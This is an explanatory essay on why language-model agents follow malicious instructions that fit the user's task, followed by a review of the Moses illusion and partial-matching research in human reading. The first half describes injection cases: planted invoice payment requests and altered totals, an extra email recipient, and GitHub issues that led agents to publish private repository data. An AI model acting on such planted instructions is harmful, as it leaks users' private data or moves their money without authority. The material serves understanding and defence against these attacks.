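# Why language model agents follow malicious instructions that fit the user's task

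## What is a task-adjacent malicious instruction?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools, such as a browser, an email account or a code shell. Much of what the tools return, such as web pages, incoming emails and shared files, comes from people other than the user. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants an instruction in this material, hoping that the agent will act on it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* compares the technique to phishing, with the model in place of the person who receives the fraudulent email.

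An injection is task-adjacent if it shares the subject, actions or apparent purpose of the user's task. Agents seem to find these injections harder to reject than unrelated ones. Task-adjacent injections also look more like the attacks that work in practice. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through believable pretexts, more than blunt orders to drop the original task.

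### How an agent reads

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, describe the working cycle with a cooking assistant. The user asks it to find a healthy dinner recipe and order the ingredients. The agent searches a recipe database, which is an action, and gets back a list of recipes, which is tool output. It asks the user to choose one, fetches the ingredients, checks the pantry and orders what is missing. In their notation, the model *f* draws each action from everything in front of it:

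aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

Here *p* is the user's request, *Tr* is the record of earlier actions and their results, and *M* is what the agent has stored from earlier sessions. An ingredient list returned two steps ago is an input alongside the request, and it can shape the next action just as directly.

An agent asked to buy the ingredients for a recipe cannot know what to buy until it has read the recipe. *ARGUS* (2026), a proposal for defending agents, calls a task context-dependent when the correct next action depends on what the agent finds along the way. Most useful tasks are context-dependent. An agent that let nothing it read affect its actions would be safe from injection, but it could not do these tasks.

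*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the same situation in terms of the model's input. The model receives system instructions, the user's request, tool output and its own reasoning as one continuous stream of tokens, or word fragments. Developers label each stretch of the stream with a role, such as system, user or tool. These roles have different levels of authority, so the model should do what the user wants and draw information from tool output without following instructions in it.

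Nothing forces the model to respect those labels. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with one that databases once had. Programmers solved the database problem by sending commands and data separately, so that the database engine can never run a stored value as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and David C doubts that anyone will find an equally complete fix for prompt injection.

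### One invoice, two requests

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice with a request near the bottom to pay the balance into the account printed beneath it. If the user has told the agent to pay the invoice, the agent should follow that request. It is a legitimate embedded instruction because it appears in tool output and serves the user's task. If the user has asked only for a summary, the agent should report that the supplier wants payment, but not pay. The right response to the same words depends on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a document that includes instructions on where to send a completed report. Siu and colleagues use an instruction to delete a file, which is routine cleanup in one setting and destruction of data in another.

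So neither the wording of an instruction nor its relevance to the task can settle whether it is an attack. The request for payment, for instance, is relevant to both users. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran et al., 2026) proposes authority as the test. It defines outside content as an injection when the content attempts to influence a decision that its source has no authority to determine. In one example, the user asks an agent to resolve a dispute over a damaged item and names the platform's order record as the basis for the refund. The record authorizes $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. The agent has every reason to read that evidence, and a false figure in it need not look like a command, but it is still an injection because the buyer has no authority to set the amount. If the user had asked only what reason the buyer gave, a false story about the damage would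 be ordinary misinformation, because the buyer is the source the user wants for that question.

The same test applies to the invoice. When the user wants the supplier paid into the account the company has on file, a different account number on the invoice is an attempt to override that choice.

An injection can contain only true statements. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies sellers who write content about their own product that steers a personal agent toward recommending it. The recommendation can be relevant, accurate and within the agent's permissions. The researchers still treat the content as an injection because, they argue, permission to publish a product page doesn't give a seller authority over someone else's agent.

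In practice, an agent may be unable to tell whether an instruction is authorized. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. The agent fails its user if it ignores the email when the approval is real, and falls for an attack if it pays when the sender invented the approval, but the email reads the same either way. They built 4,200 pairs of work emails that differ in a single clause, and gave the agent each email under two kinds of user request, one that allowed only reading and one that allowed a reply. Whether a reply was appropriate depended on what the user had delegated. Zhang and colleagues avoid this difficulty because the user's request in each of their 90 test cases names the source that settles the matter, but Abdelnabi and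 Bagdasarian note that real users tend to delegate in casual and ambiguous language.

### Varying the example

Chang and colleagues sort injections along nine dimensions. The three that matter for task-adjacent attacks compare the injection with the user's task. The other six cover properties such as whether the system trusts the source, whether a person could see the instruction, and whether it is meant to alter the agent's memory.

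Topic relation is the dimension closest to what people usually mean when they say an instruction "fits" a task. An on-topic injection is meant to make an unauthorized change to the information or actions involved in the user's task, while an off-topic one is meant to redirect the agent to an unrelated subject or activity. Intended effect separates injections meant to add, remove, replace or reorder the agent's actions from those meant to change only the content of those actions, such as an amount, a recipient or the text of an answer. Original-task completion describes whether the attacker intends the user's task to be completed correctly. All three dimensions describe the attacker's intent, regardless of what the agent does.

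| What the injection seeks | Topic relation | Intended effect | User's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advertisement for an unrelated product in place of the invoice summary | Off-topic | Changed content | Disrupted |
| A summary that gives the total as $50 when the invoice shows $500 | On-topic | Changed content | Disrupted |
| Payment of the invoice, when the user asked for a summary | On-topic, if the task is read broadly | New action | Preserved |
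| A copy to an outsider, when the user asked the agent to send the invoice to a supervisor | On-topic | Changed content, if one message goes to both addresses | Preserved |

These examples all come from Chang and colleagues, though in their version the extra recipient gets a report. They label each example only on the dimension it illustrates, and the other labels follow from their definitions.

These differences affect how easily the attack can be caught. A user who asked for a summary will notice if they get an advertisement instead, but one who reads that the total is $50 may have no reason to check the invoice. A rule that lets the agent read but never pay would stop the extra payment but not the false total, which needs no forbidden tool. The extra recipient may be the hardest of the four to catch, because the supervisor has the invoice, the agent used the email tool as the task required,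 and the only trace is one more address. Chang and colleagues observe that an attack that changes only content and preserves the task gets past checks on the agent's actions and on whether it finished the job.

Researchers therefore score two outcomes separately. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the injection asks. Utility is the share of the user's tasks that the agent completes correctly. Both measures are needed because an agent that copies in the outsider can still complete the user's task, while one that refuses to act on anything in an email resists the attacks but also fails to pay the user's invoices. An attack success rate is also hard to interpret without a description of the attacks. Chang and colleagues used their taxonomy to generate new cases, and some of these succeeded against an agent that had resisted all the original cases.

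### How broad is the task?

The table's entry for the invoice payment is hedged because it is hard to define whether two tasks share a topic. Paying an invoice and summarizing it concern the same document and the same debt, but they are different jobs with different consequences.

Chang and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to automate the labeling. They gave 1,049 attack cases to four OpenAI models and compared the models' labels with human labels. On topic relation, the three newer models generally agreed with the human labels more often than the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, and the gap was widest on banking tasks. The newer models still disagreed with some human labels. In one case, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill, and the injection demanded a separate transfer whose description would reveal which music service the user subscribed to. GPT-5.6-Luna labeled the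 injection on-topic, as a change to the payment. The human label was off-topic, because the two tasks shared only the act of sending money.

The human labels also depend on the researchers' conventions. Chang and colleagues treat booking a hotel and booking a flight as different topics, although both are travel. They suggest that providers define the boundary for their own applications, and a company whose agent sells package holidays could reasonably count both as one topic. They also label an injection on-topic if even one of its aims relates to the outcome the user wanted, so a mostly unrelated demand can still count as on-topic.

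Whether an instruction is on-topic also depends on how broad the user's request is. OpenAI advises users against telling an agent to review their email and take whatever action is needed, because such a broad request makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model. Under such a request, almost any instruction in an email is on-topic. A finding that on-topic injections succeed more often therefore depends in part on how broadly someone interprets the task.

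### Four meanings of "plausible"

Writers on prompt injection often describe dangerous injections as plausible, aligned with the task, or contextual. These words cover at least four properties, and an injection can have one without the others.

A malicious instruction can be adjacent to the user's task by sharing its subject, as the false invoice total does, or by involving the same kind of action. The transfer that exposed the music subscription was a payment inserted into a payment task, though the two payments were unrelated. An instruction can also share the subject but involve a different action, as when the user wants a summary of an invoice and the injected instruction is to pay it.

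An injection can also include a *stated reason* why the step is needed. Zhang and colleagues isolate this property better than most by holding the task, the attacker, the requested action and the harmful outcome fixed and changing only the justification. The request for an inflated refund may come with no reason, or it may rest on an invented policy, a threatened consequence, a supposed limit of the payment system, a misreading of the displayed price or a false statement of what the record authorizes.

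The last property is *wording that sounds like the user*. Ye and colleagues argue that models judge who is speaking largely from how the text sounds, even when it is labeled as coming from someone else. If so, an instruction written in the user's style could succeed even if it is unrelated to the task and includes no reason. This failure would be quite different from being deceived by a plausible excuse.

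Experiments often vary these properties together. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of agents that operate web browsers, tests what it calls task-aligned injections, which imitate helpful suggestions, system notices or refinements of the task. A helpful suggestion mainly supplies a reason, a system notice appears to come from a trusted source, and a refinement stays close to the task's subject. When a mixed group like this succeeds, the result shows that agents are vulnerable to it, but not which properties are responsible.

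### The GitHub issue case

The best-known demonstration has the same ambiguity. GitHub hosts code in public or private repositories, and anyone can file an issue (a bug report or a request) on a public one. *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a test that the security firm Invariant Labs ran on repositories it had set up for the purpose. The researchers planted a malicious issue in a public repository that held a simple game. The user then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the user's private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed code change) that anyone could read. The leaked details included the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The connection between the agent and GitHub had no bug, and every tool worked as its makers intended.

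More than a year later, in July 2026, Levi's *GitLost* reported a similar result against GitHub's own agent. This time the planted issue resembled a routine request from a sales executive, and the agent posted the contents of a private file as a public comment.

Chang and colleagues classify the 2025 attack as on-topic and task-preserving, because the malicious actions entered through the workflow the user had authorized and ran alongside the requested work. The on-topic label is debatable, because under their own labeling rules a shared platform or tool is not enough to make an injection on-topic, and the user's salary has little to do with bugs in a game. The attack clearly did use the same kinds of actions as the task, since agents that handle issues routinely read repositories and open pull requests. Placing the instruction in an issue probably helped too, since an issue is a request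 to whoever maintains the code, and an instruction inside one looks like part of the job. But Invariant Labs, which describes its injections as "relatively simplistic", did not test an unrelated demand in the same place for comparison, so the agent might have obeyed a cruder injection too.

People make a seemingly similar mistake when they overlook a wrong word because it fits the surrounding meaning. In the Moses illusion, for example, readers answer a question about the animals Moses took on the ark without noticing that the ark was Noah's. If agents miss task-adjacent injections for the same reason, what helps careless readers might also help agents. An agent that notices the instruction but mistakes it for the user's own would need a different remedy.

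## Why do people miss errors that fit the surrounding meaning?

The Moses illusion is named after the trivia question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", even when they know that the Ark was Noah's. Psychologists call such a mistake a semantic illusion if the person knows the right word.

Erickson and Mattson first documented the effect in *From Words to Meaning* (1981). They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer, but participants still gave the ordinary answer to 52.3% of the distorted questions (Speckmann and Unkelbach, *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, 2021). They missed the error in the Moses question most often, 81% of the time (Bohan, *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, 2007). Another question asked what had swallowed Joshua in the biblical story, where the right name is Jonah.

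People miss these errors even when they know the correct answer. Erickson and Mattson tested participants' knowledge afterwards and counted an answer as a miss only if the person knew the right name. This test is imperfect, because reading a distorted question can make people worse at recalling the true fact later, but the flaw seems to matter little in practice. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) note in *Moses illusions, fast and slow* that when Speckmann and Unkelbach dropped every trial on which a participant failed the knowledge test, the illusion rate fell only from 54% to 52%.

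The effect has held up for four decades. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008), students were asked in ordinary print how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, and 15 of 17 answered "two", although the Ark was Noah's. The effect also occurs with questions that have nothing to do with the Bible. Bohan reports that nearly 90% of people said yes when asked whether a man can marry his widow's sister, even though a man who has a widow is dead.

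How often people miss these errors depends on the task. When Erickson and Mattson turned their questions into statements for people to judge true or false, the miss rate fell to 26.5%. Questions may produce more misses because people have to find the answer as well as check the wording.

### Close substitutes and distant ones

Erickson and Mattson also varied the wrong name. Almost everyone objects when the question names Nixon instead of Moses. Other researchers used less extreme substitutes and also found that people notice the error more often when the wrong name is less related to the right one. Van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) compared names closely related to the right one, such as Moses for Noah, with less related names, such as Adam. Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) made a similar comparison. In Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990), some participants first learned word pairs that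 linked Moses or Adam with "ark" or "animals".

All the figures below come from Dutch experiments in which people judged statements true or false. Büttner collected the results in *Moses and the Ark* (2002).

| Experiment | Close substitute missed | Less related substitute missed |
|---|---|---|
| Van Oostendorp and de Mul | 29% | 16% |
| Van Oostendorp and Kok, no training | 30% | 17% |
| Van Oostendorp and Kok, after word-pair training | 44% | 32% |
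| Van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans | about 25% | about 10% |

Learning to say "ark" alongside "Adam" nearly doubled how often people missed the error with the less related names, even though it didn't teach them that Adam sailed in an ark. So a wrong word can become harder to reject merely because people have recently encountered it next to other words in the sentence.

People also miss errors of this kind when the correct term appeared earlier in the text they are reading, not only when they learned it years before. In *The Moses Illusion in reading comprehension*, Cook (2000) had participants read passages that later used the wrong term for something already mentioned. Reading times indicated that they missed the error more often when the wrong term shared many features with the right one.

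Similar sound seems to matter less than similar meaning, though the two are hard to separate. Shafto and MacKay (2000) asked people about the famous line that Louis Armstrong uttered when he first set foot on the moon. Many didn't notice that the first name should have been Neil. Shafto and MacKay attributed such misses to the similar sound of the names, since a jazz musician and an astronaut have little in common. Büttner objects that both men were famous Americans, and that the surname "Armstrong" fits a question about the moon landing whatever first name comes before it.

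### The survivors problem

Barton and Sanford (1993) tested how much an error's fit with the whole situation affects whether people notice it. Participants read about a tourist flight that crashed on the border between France and Spain, scattering wreckage in both countries. The authorities in the story were deciding where to bury the survivors, and participants had to say where the burial should take place. Bohan reports that about a third did not notice that the survivors were alive and so should not be buried.

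Noticing this error requires no special knowledge, because everyone knows what a survivor is. Experimenters can also change the situation while keeping the mistake the same. In a shorter version, Barton and Sanford asked some people about burying survivors of an air crash and others about burying survivors of a bicycle accident, using four wordings. According to Büttner's table, between 26% and 46% of people noticed the error in the air-crash versions, against 73% to 93% in the bicycle versions. People expect both survivors and burials after an air crash, but a burial after a bicycle accident is unusual enough to make them reconsider the question.

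Barton and Sanford then replaced "survivors" with "surviving dead" as the people to be buried, and only 23% of participants noticed anything wrong. The phrase contradicts itself, so participants should have caught it more often than "survivors" if they had worked out its meaning before reading on. Barton and Sanford concluded that "dead" fits a question about burial so well that readers don't examine the phrase further. On their account, people first match a text to what they know about a type of situation, and check words that fit it only superficially.

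People also noticed the error less often when the question included a detail that helped them answer it. About 76% noticed it in a basic two-sentence version that asked where to bury survivors. The share fell to 49% when the question mentioned that the survivors were mostly European, which seems relevant to the choice of burial place.

A wrong word's fit with the situation and its similarity to the right word seem to have separate effects on whether people notice it. Hannon and Daneman (2001) varied both in the same experiment. People caught 53% of errors when the wrong word was closely related to the right one and the context strongly suggested the right one, and 68% when the relation and the context were both weak. Using a less related word raised detection by 11 or 12 percentage points, while weakening the context raised it by 3 or 4. The two effects did not interact, which suggests that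 they arise in different ways.

A request for payment fits in an invoice, much as survivors fit in a story about an air crash. A malicious payment request in an invoice therefore fits its context in the way Barton and Sanford studied, but this does not show that an agent follows it for the same reason people miss the survivors error.

### What Reder and Kusbit ruled out

Reder and Kusbit tested four explanations of the illusion in *Locus of the Moses Illusion* (1991). People might notice the error but politely ignore it, fail to take in the wrong word, fail to recall the right fact, or compare the word with the fact incompletely. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) summarizes the tests.

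In conversation, people often ignore a slip and answer what the speaker must have meant. If people do this when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, they must first notice that the name is wrong, so reporting the error should be at least as easy as answering the intended question. In their Experiment 1, Reder and Kusbit told a literal group to report such errors and a gist group to ignore them and answer the intended question. Instead, the gist group was faster and answered about 76% of its questions correctly, while the literal group got between 42% and 62% right, depending on how many related terms the questions contained.

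Other evidence counts against politeness as an explanation. People still miss errors when they only have to judge whether a statement is true or false, with no speaker to help. Barton and Sanford's participants also seemed genuinely surprised when someone pointed out what they had missed.

Poor encoding, in which people skim over the wrong word and never take it in, probably doesn't explain why they miss the error. If it did, they should spend less time on the wrong word when they miss the error than when they catch it. Reder and Kusbit tested this in Experiment 4 by having participants press a key to bring up each word of the question, which let them time each word. People spent no less time on the wrong word when they missed the error, and if anything they spent longer. In an earlier study by Erickson and Mattson, participants read the questions aloud, and people who had just said "Moses"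 still answered "two". This is weaker evidence than the reading times, because saying a name aloud guarantees only that the reader has registered its sound.

**Failed retrieval.** People may know that Noah sailed the ark but fail to recall it when they need to. If so, studying the fact just beforehand should help them catch the error. Reder and Kusbit tested this in Experiments 2, 3 and 5. For example, a participant might study a sentence saying that Clark Kent becomes Superman when he changes in a phone booth, and later be asked who he becomes when he changes in a toll booth.

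Studying the facts beforehand raised correct answers in the gist task from about 75% to between 89% and 96%, and people also answered faster. But it did not reliably help them notice distortions. In Experiments 2 and 3 combined, people who had studied the facts missed 31% of the distortions, against 35% for those who had not. In Experiment 5, the figures were 24% and 29%. Better recall could explain these small differences, so failure to recall the facts may play some part. But it can't be the main problem if people still miss nearly as many errors after reading the right answer minutes earlier.

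People may take in the wrong word and recall the right fact, but not compare the two thoroughly. If this incomplete matching is the cause, people should miss errors when the wrong word has enough in common with the right one, and experiments with close and distant substitutes found that they do. Reder and Kusbit reached this explanation largely by eliminating three others, which does not rule out causes they did not test. Barton and Sanford's work suggests that people can also miss a wrong word because it suits the situation.

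### Partial matching, step by step

In the process that Reder and her colleagues call partial matching, people accept a statement because enough of it agrees with memory, without checking every part.

1. The reader takes in the words, which bring to mind the ideas of animals, an ark, and a number of each kind.
2. Together these ideas call up a stored fact: Noah took two animals of each kind on the ark.
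3. The reader compares the question with this fact. The animals and the ark match exactly. Moses and Noah are different people, but the reader compares only some of their features.
4. Enough of those features agree, so the reader accepts the match.
5. The reader takes the missing number from the stored fact and says "two".

Moses and Noah are both male leaders in the Old Testament who received messages from God, and God's commands to both involved water. Nixon was also a man and a leader, but he shares none of the biblical features, so a reader can reject him after comparing only a few features. To reject Moses, the reader has to reach a feature that distinguishes him from Noah, such as the parting of the sea. Kamas and colleagues found that people object more often if an earlier question has just reminded them of such a difference.

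The amount of overlap readers require depends on the situation. Kamas and colleagues describe readers as setting a criterion for this, and later argued that some apparent improvements in noticing errors come only from a greater readiness to call any question distorted.

The rest of the sentence also affects whether people notice an error. Reder and Cleeremans (1990) varied how many terms in a question related to the fact it asked about. When participants had to report distortions, they got 63% right with few related terms and 34% with many. The number of related terms made no such difference when participants could ignore distortions. Each additional term that agrees with the stored fact adds to the overall match, so a single disagreement counts for less. Carnegie Mellon University's *Factor Affecting Comprehension and Parsing*, a page on Reder's research, attributes the failure to strong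 activation from the other elements of the question.

Reder and Cleeremans also sketched how a small neural network could make the same mistake. It would learn true statements, such as that Noah took two animals of each kind on the ark, by adjusting the connections between its input and output units. Each concept is a pattern of activity over many input units, and similar concepts have overlapping patterns. If the trained network is given most of the sentence with Moses in place of Noah, its input is nearly the same, so it completes the sentence in the same way. The model explains how people can answer a distorted question but, as Büttner points out, not how they detect the distortion, because a large mismatch between input and output could equally mean that the network has not learned the answer.

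Partial matching causes trouble in experiments because psychologists choose the wrong words on purpose. In ordinary life it is useful and probably unavoidable. People rarely ask about a fact in the same words that someone else learned it in, and a friend looks slightly different at each meeting. If memory required exact matches, people could not answer most questions or recognize their friends.

### A rough check before a close one

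Partial matching does not explain why people don't look more carefully when they know that some questions contain errors. Park and Reder, in *Moses Illusion* (2004), explain this by dividing detection into two stages. First, a rough, automatic check compares the overall sense of the sentence with memory. If the fit is poor, the check flags a possible mismatch, and the person then inspects the wording closely to find out what is wrong. Otherwise, the close inspection never starts. Song and Schwarz call this the best-supported account of the illusion at the time they were writing.

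The account explains why knowledge and effort help so little. People who have just studied the story of Noah would spot the error if they inspected the name, but nothing prompts them to do so. It also explains why people easily catch Nixon, a name that fails even the rough check. Under this account, people miss errors that pass the rough check, even if those errors would be obvious on inspection.

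Van Oostendorp and de Mul found that people took longer to accept a false statement than to reject one, and Reder and Kusbit's participants did not rush past the words they failed to question. These results are hard to explain if people miss errors only because they skip close inspection, since skipping it should make them faster. Bohan suggests that some people may process the sentence quite deeply and still miss the error. Being unsure of the fact may also be enough to make people slow and inaccurate.

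Beucler and colleagues tested whether people need slow, careful thought to avoid the illusion. In their first experiment, 100 people answered 20 multiple-choice questions, half of them distorted. For each question, they first had five seconds to answer while remembering the positions of four crosses in a grid, a task meant to leave little capacity for reflection. They then saw the question again and could take as long as they liked to answer.

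On distorted questions, 20.4% of quick answers were correct. Reflection raised this to 35.9%, but people who missed an error at first usually missed it again, and they answered wrongly both times on 62.9% of distorted questions. Slightly more than half of the correct final answers had been correct from the start. On the undistorted versions, 89.1% of quick answers were correct, so people were probably not guessing.

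These results are consistent with the two-stage account, which allows the rough check to be fast. But they count against a simpler account in which everyone first thinks "two" and a careful minority then corrects it. Some people seem to sense at once that Moses is wrong. The others often still miss the error when they look again with unlimited time, perhaps because they only repeat the same rough check.

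### Good-enough processing

The illusion is one case of a wider pattern in how people understand language. Ferreira, Bailey and Ferraro (2002) argued that readers often settle for an interpretation that is good enough for what they are doing, whereas the traditional view in psycholinguistics is that readers work out the meaning of each word and combine these meanings according to the grammar of the sentence. Some of the evidence for good-enough interpretation comes from sentences that contain no false facts.

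Christianson and colleagues (2001) gave people the sentence "While Anna dressed the baby played in the crib." Readers tend to think Anna is dressing the baby until they reach "played" and have to revise. The correct reading is that Anna dressed herself. Afterwards, participants correctly reported that the baby had played in the crib, but they were also more likely to say that Anna had dressed the baby than people who had read an unambiguous version. Those who read the ambiguous sentence had revised enough to make sense of its second half without discarding their mistaken reading of the first.

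People can also interpret a sentence according to what they expect instead of its literal meaning. Ferreira (2003) found that people made more mistakes about who did what in passive sentences, such as "The dog was bitten by the man," than in active ones, and tended to interpret them as describing the more plausible event. Wason and Reich (1979) asked people to paraphrase the sentence "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored." Literally, this means that people should ignore all head injuries, even trivial ones. Many people paraphrased it as advice to take head injuries seriously, which is surely what a speaker would intend.

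In later versions of the good-enough view, which Beucler and colleagues summarize, two processes run in parallel. A fast one uses rules of thumb and general knowledge, while a slower one works through the grammar and word meanings in detail. The fast process often finishes first, and people then act on its result. Partial matching can be seen as one such rule of thumb, used to compare a sentence with memory. The good-enough view is broader than partial matching but less specific, since it leaves open which features of Moses a reader will compare and how close a match they will accept.

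Researchers disagree about whether partial analysis is a normal part of understanding language. MacDonald, Pearlmutter and Seidenberg (1994) accepted that a listener can sometimes get by with a partial analysis, but regarded such cases as degenerate. Bohan argues instead that readers often leave a meaning unspecified because they have no need to settle it. For example, if an engineer coupled an engine to a boxcar and "sent it to London", "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train. Readers disagree about which, but most have little trouble with the sentence. The Moses illusion supports Bohan's view to some extent, since people miss the error even when told to look for it. But Büttner found that people rated the sentences used in these experiments as different from ordinary prose in several respects, so the rates of missed errors may not carry over to everyday reading.

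### Does the brain register a missed error?

People who answer "two" say they noticed nothing, but part of the brain might still have registered the mismatch. To find out, researchers place electrodes on the scalp and record voltage changes just after a person reads a word.

One such change, the N400, is a negative wave that peaks about 400 milliseconds after the word appears. It is larger for words that do not fit, such as "socks" in a sentence about spreading something on warm bread. The common interpretation, according to *A time and place for language comprehension*, is that a misfitting word is harder to integrate with what came before. A later positive wave, the P600, peaks around 600 milliseconds and often follows grammatical errors, according to *Category Mistakes Electrified*.

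A wrong word can produce an N400 even if it is close in topic. *An EEG Analysis of Honorification in Japanese* reports that Van de Meerendonk and colleagues found an N400 when Dutch readers saw "eyebrow" in place of "retina" in a sentence listing parts of the eye. This result doesn't show what happens when a reader overlooks such a word.

Bohan recorded brain responses to errors that are hard to detect and compared the errors participants reported with those they missed. Reported errors produced a late positive wave, while missed errors left only weak signs of unconscious processing, which Bohan says need replication. Similarly, in his eye-tracking experiments, readers who caught an error showed severe disruption in their eye movements after a slight delay, while those who missed it showed little or none. The late positive wave may therefore reflect noticing the error, or making sense of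 the sentence afterwards, rather than an earlier signal that some readers ignore.

Confidence ratings provide better evidence that people partly register errors they fail to report. Across three experiments, Beucler and colleagues found that people who gave the wrong answer to a distorted question were less confident than people who answered the undistorted version, even when they answered quickly under time pressure. Each question appeared undistorted for half the participants and distorted for the rest, so the difficulty of the topic can't easily explain the difference. Both how much doubt people showed and how often they caught the error tended to depend on how closely the wrong word was related to the right one.

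These people may have been less confident without knowing that the name was wrong. They may have sensed vaguely that the question was odd, or felt less sure of the number two because Moses is less strongly linked to the ark than Noah. Beucler and colleagues interpret the result as a conflict between two intuitions, one favoring the familiar answer and one favoring an objection to the question.

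## What helps people notice such errors?

If people partly sense the errors they miss, a nudge might be enough to make them object. Psychologists have tried capital letters, hard-to-read fonts, warnings and cash rewards. Several of these raise the number of errors people report, but people may be objecting to more questions of every kind rather than getting better at telling distorted questions from sound ones. The number of errors caught can't settle which, since a person could catch them all by rejecting every question.

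### Better detection or more suspicion?

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analyzing such judgments, separates these possibilities with two measurements. The hit rate, H, is the share of distorted questions that a person flags as distorted, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of sound questions that the person flags as distorted.

The theory assumes that every question seems wrong to some degree. Distorted questions seem more wrong on average, but both kinds vary, so a sound question about an unfamiliar subject can seem odder than one about Moses and the ark. In the simplest version, the impressions left by each kind of question form a bell curve, and the two curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their peaks. The criterion, c, is how wrong a question must seem before the person objects, measured from the midpoint between the peaks:

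d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell the two kinds of question apart. A high c means the person needs a lot of evidence before objecting.

In an invented example, readers flag 60% of distorted questions and 10% of sound ones. The z values are 0.25 and −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5 and c about 0.5. After their teacher urges them to be more careful, they flag 75% of distorted questions and 22% of sound ones. The z values become 0.67 and −0.77, so d′ is about 1.4 and c about 0.05. The readers catch a quarter more errors because they object on less evidence, but they are no better at telling distorted questions from sound ones.

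Such a change can still be worthwhile if a missed error does much more harm than a false alarm. It is less worthwhile when errors are rare, as they are in most of what an agent reads, because nearly all the extra alarms will be false.

### Pointing at the wrong word

Early experiments suggested that people catch the error more often when something draws their attention to it. Brédart and Modolo (1988) asked people to judge statements such as "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark." According to Büttner's table of results, people missed 9% of errors when the sentence emphasized the wrong name this way and 34% when it emphasized another word. Brédart and Docquier (1989) underlined and capitalized a word instead. People missed 14% of errors when the marked word was the wrong one and 32% when it was a different word.

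Kamas and colleagues pointed out that Brédart and Modolo had not included matching true statements, such as "It was Noah who took two animals of each kind," so nobody could tell whether the emphasis made people reject true statements too. Kamas and colleagues therefore ran a series of experiments in which half the questions were undistorted. Participants usually had to answer those questions and say "can't say" to the distorted ones.

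In Experiment 1, 27 students first studied the true facts. Some facts had the key name in capitals ("NOAH took two animals of each kind into the ark"), some had the answer in capitals ("TWO"), and some had no capitals. The students later missed 24% of distortions if they had studied the name in capitals, 33% if they had studied the answer in capitals, and 29% if there were no capitals. But d′ was about the same in all three conditions (3.1, 2.9 and 3.1). The difference seemed to come from a shift in the criterion, although that shift was too small to be statistically reliable.

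Experiment 2 tested whether answering a question gets in the way of checking it for errors. If so, people say "two" because they find an answer before they find the error. Half of the 52 participants did the usual task, while the others only had to press a button marked "distorted" or "normal". The button group took longer and flagged more of the distorted questions, but it also flagged more of the normal ones and was no better at telling the two apart. The experiment therefore did not support this explanation.

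Kamas and colleagues then put the capitals in the question itself and asked how many animals of each kind MOSES took on the ark. They expected people to have no difficulty with this. They ran the experiment twice, the second time counting only questions on which participants knew the relevant fact. The table shows the results of these experiments and of Experiment 4, which used a different kind of hint.

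| Change to the task | Distorted questions flagged | Sound questions flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking only for errors (Experiment 2) | 40% → 62% | 5% → 11% | 1.70 → 1.62 |
| Key word in capitals (Experiment 3A) | 48% → 62% | 4% → 9% | 2.34 → 2.23 |
| Key word in capitals (Experiment 3B) | 53% → 66% | 4% → 6% | 2.43 → 2.54 |
| Earlier question about a distinguishing feature (Experiment 4) | 47% → 59% | 4% → 3% | 2.46 → 2.95 |

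Capitals helped people flag more distortions, but they still missed about one in four, compared with one in three without capitals. Whether their sensitivity improved depends on the measure. Kamas and colleagues relied mainly on A′, which does not assume bell curves and runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. A′ rose reliably in both experiments, by 0.03 or 0.04, while d′ did not change reliably in either. The criterion for calling a question distorted also fell in both experiments, so at best capitals made people slightly better at finding errors and also readier to suspect any question that contained a capitalized word.

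### Features instead of words

Putting the name in capitals did not come close to eliminating the illusion, though it should have if people missed the error because they paid too little attention to the name. Kamas and colleagues therefore concluded that partial matching works on the separate features of Moses and Noah rather than on whole words.

Capitals make the whole word stand out, including the features that Moses shares with Noah. Kamas and colleagues illustrate this with a fixed supply of mental activation that all the words in a question share. If "Moses" usually receives a sixth of the supply and emphasis raises this to a quarter, the features of Moses split the larger amount in the same proportions as before. The parting of the sea, which could reveal the mistake, gets more activation, but so do the features that make Moses seem to fit, such as his beard and his place in the Bible.

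A hint that brings out only the distinguishing features should therefore work better. In Experiment 4, 43 students answered an extra question just before each test question. This extra question might be about something that sets Moses apart from Noah ("What sea did Moses part?"), something the two have in common ("What religions study the story of Moses?"), or an unrelated subject. Students missed 30% of distortions after a question about a difference, 41% after one about a similarity and 42% after an unrelated one.

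The control question about religions also mentions Moses, so merely thinking about him beforehand is not enough to expose the error. Greater suspicion is also unlikely to explain the result, because false alarms did not rise and the students said afterwards that they had not noticed different types of question.

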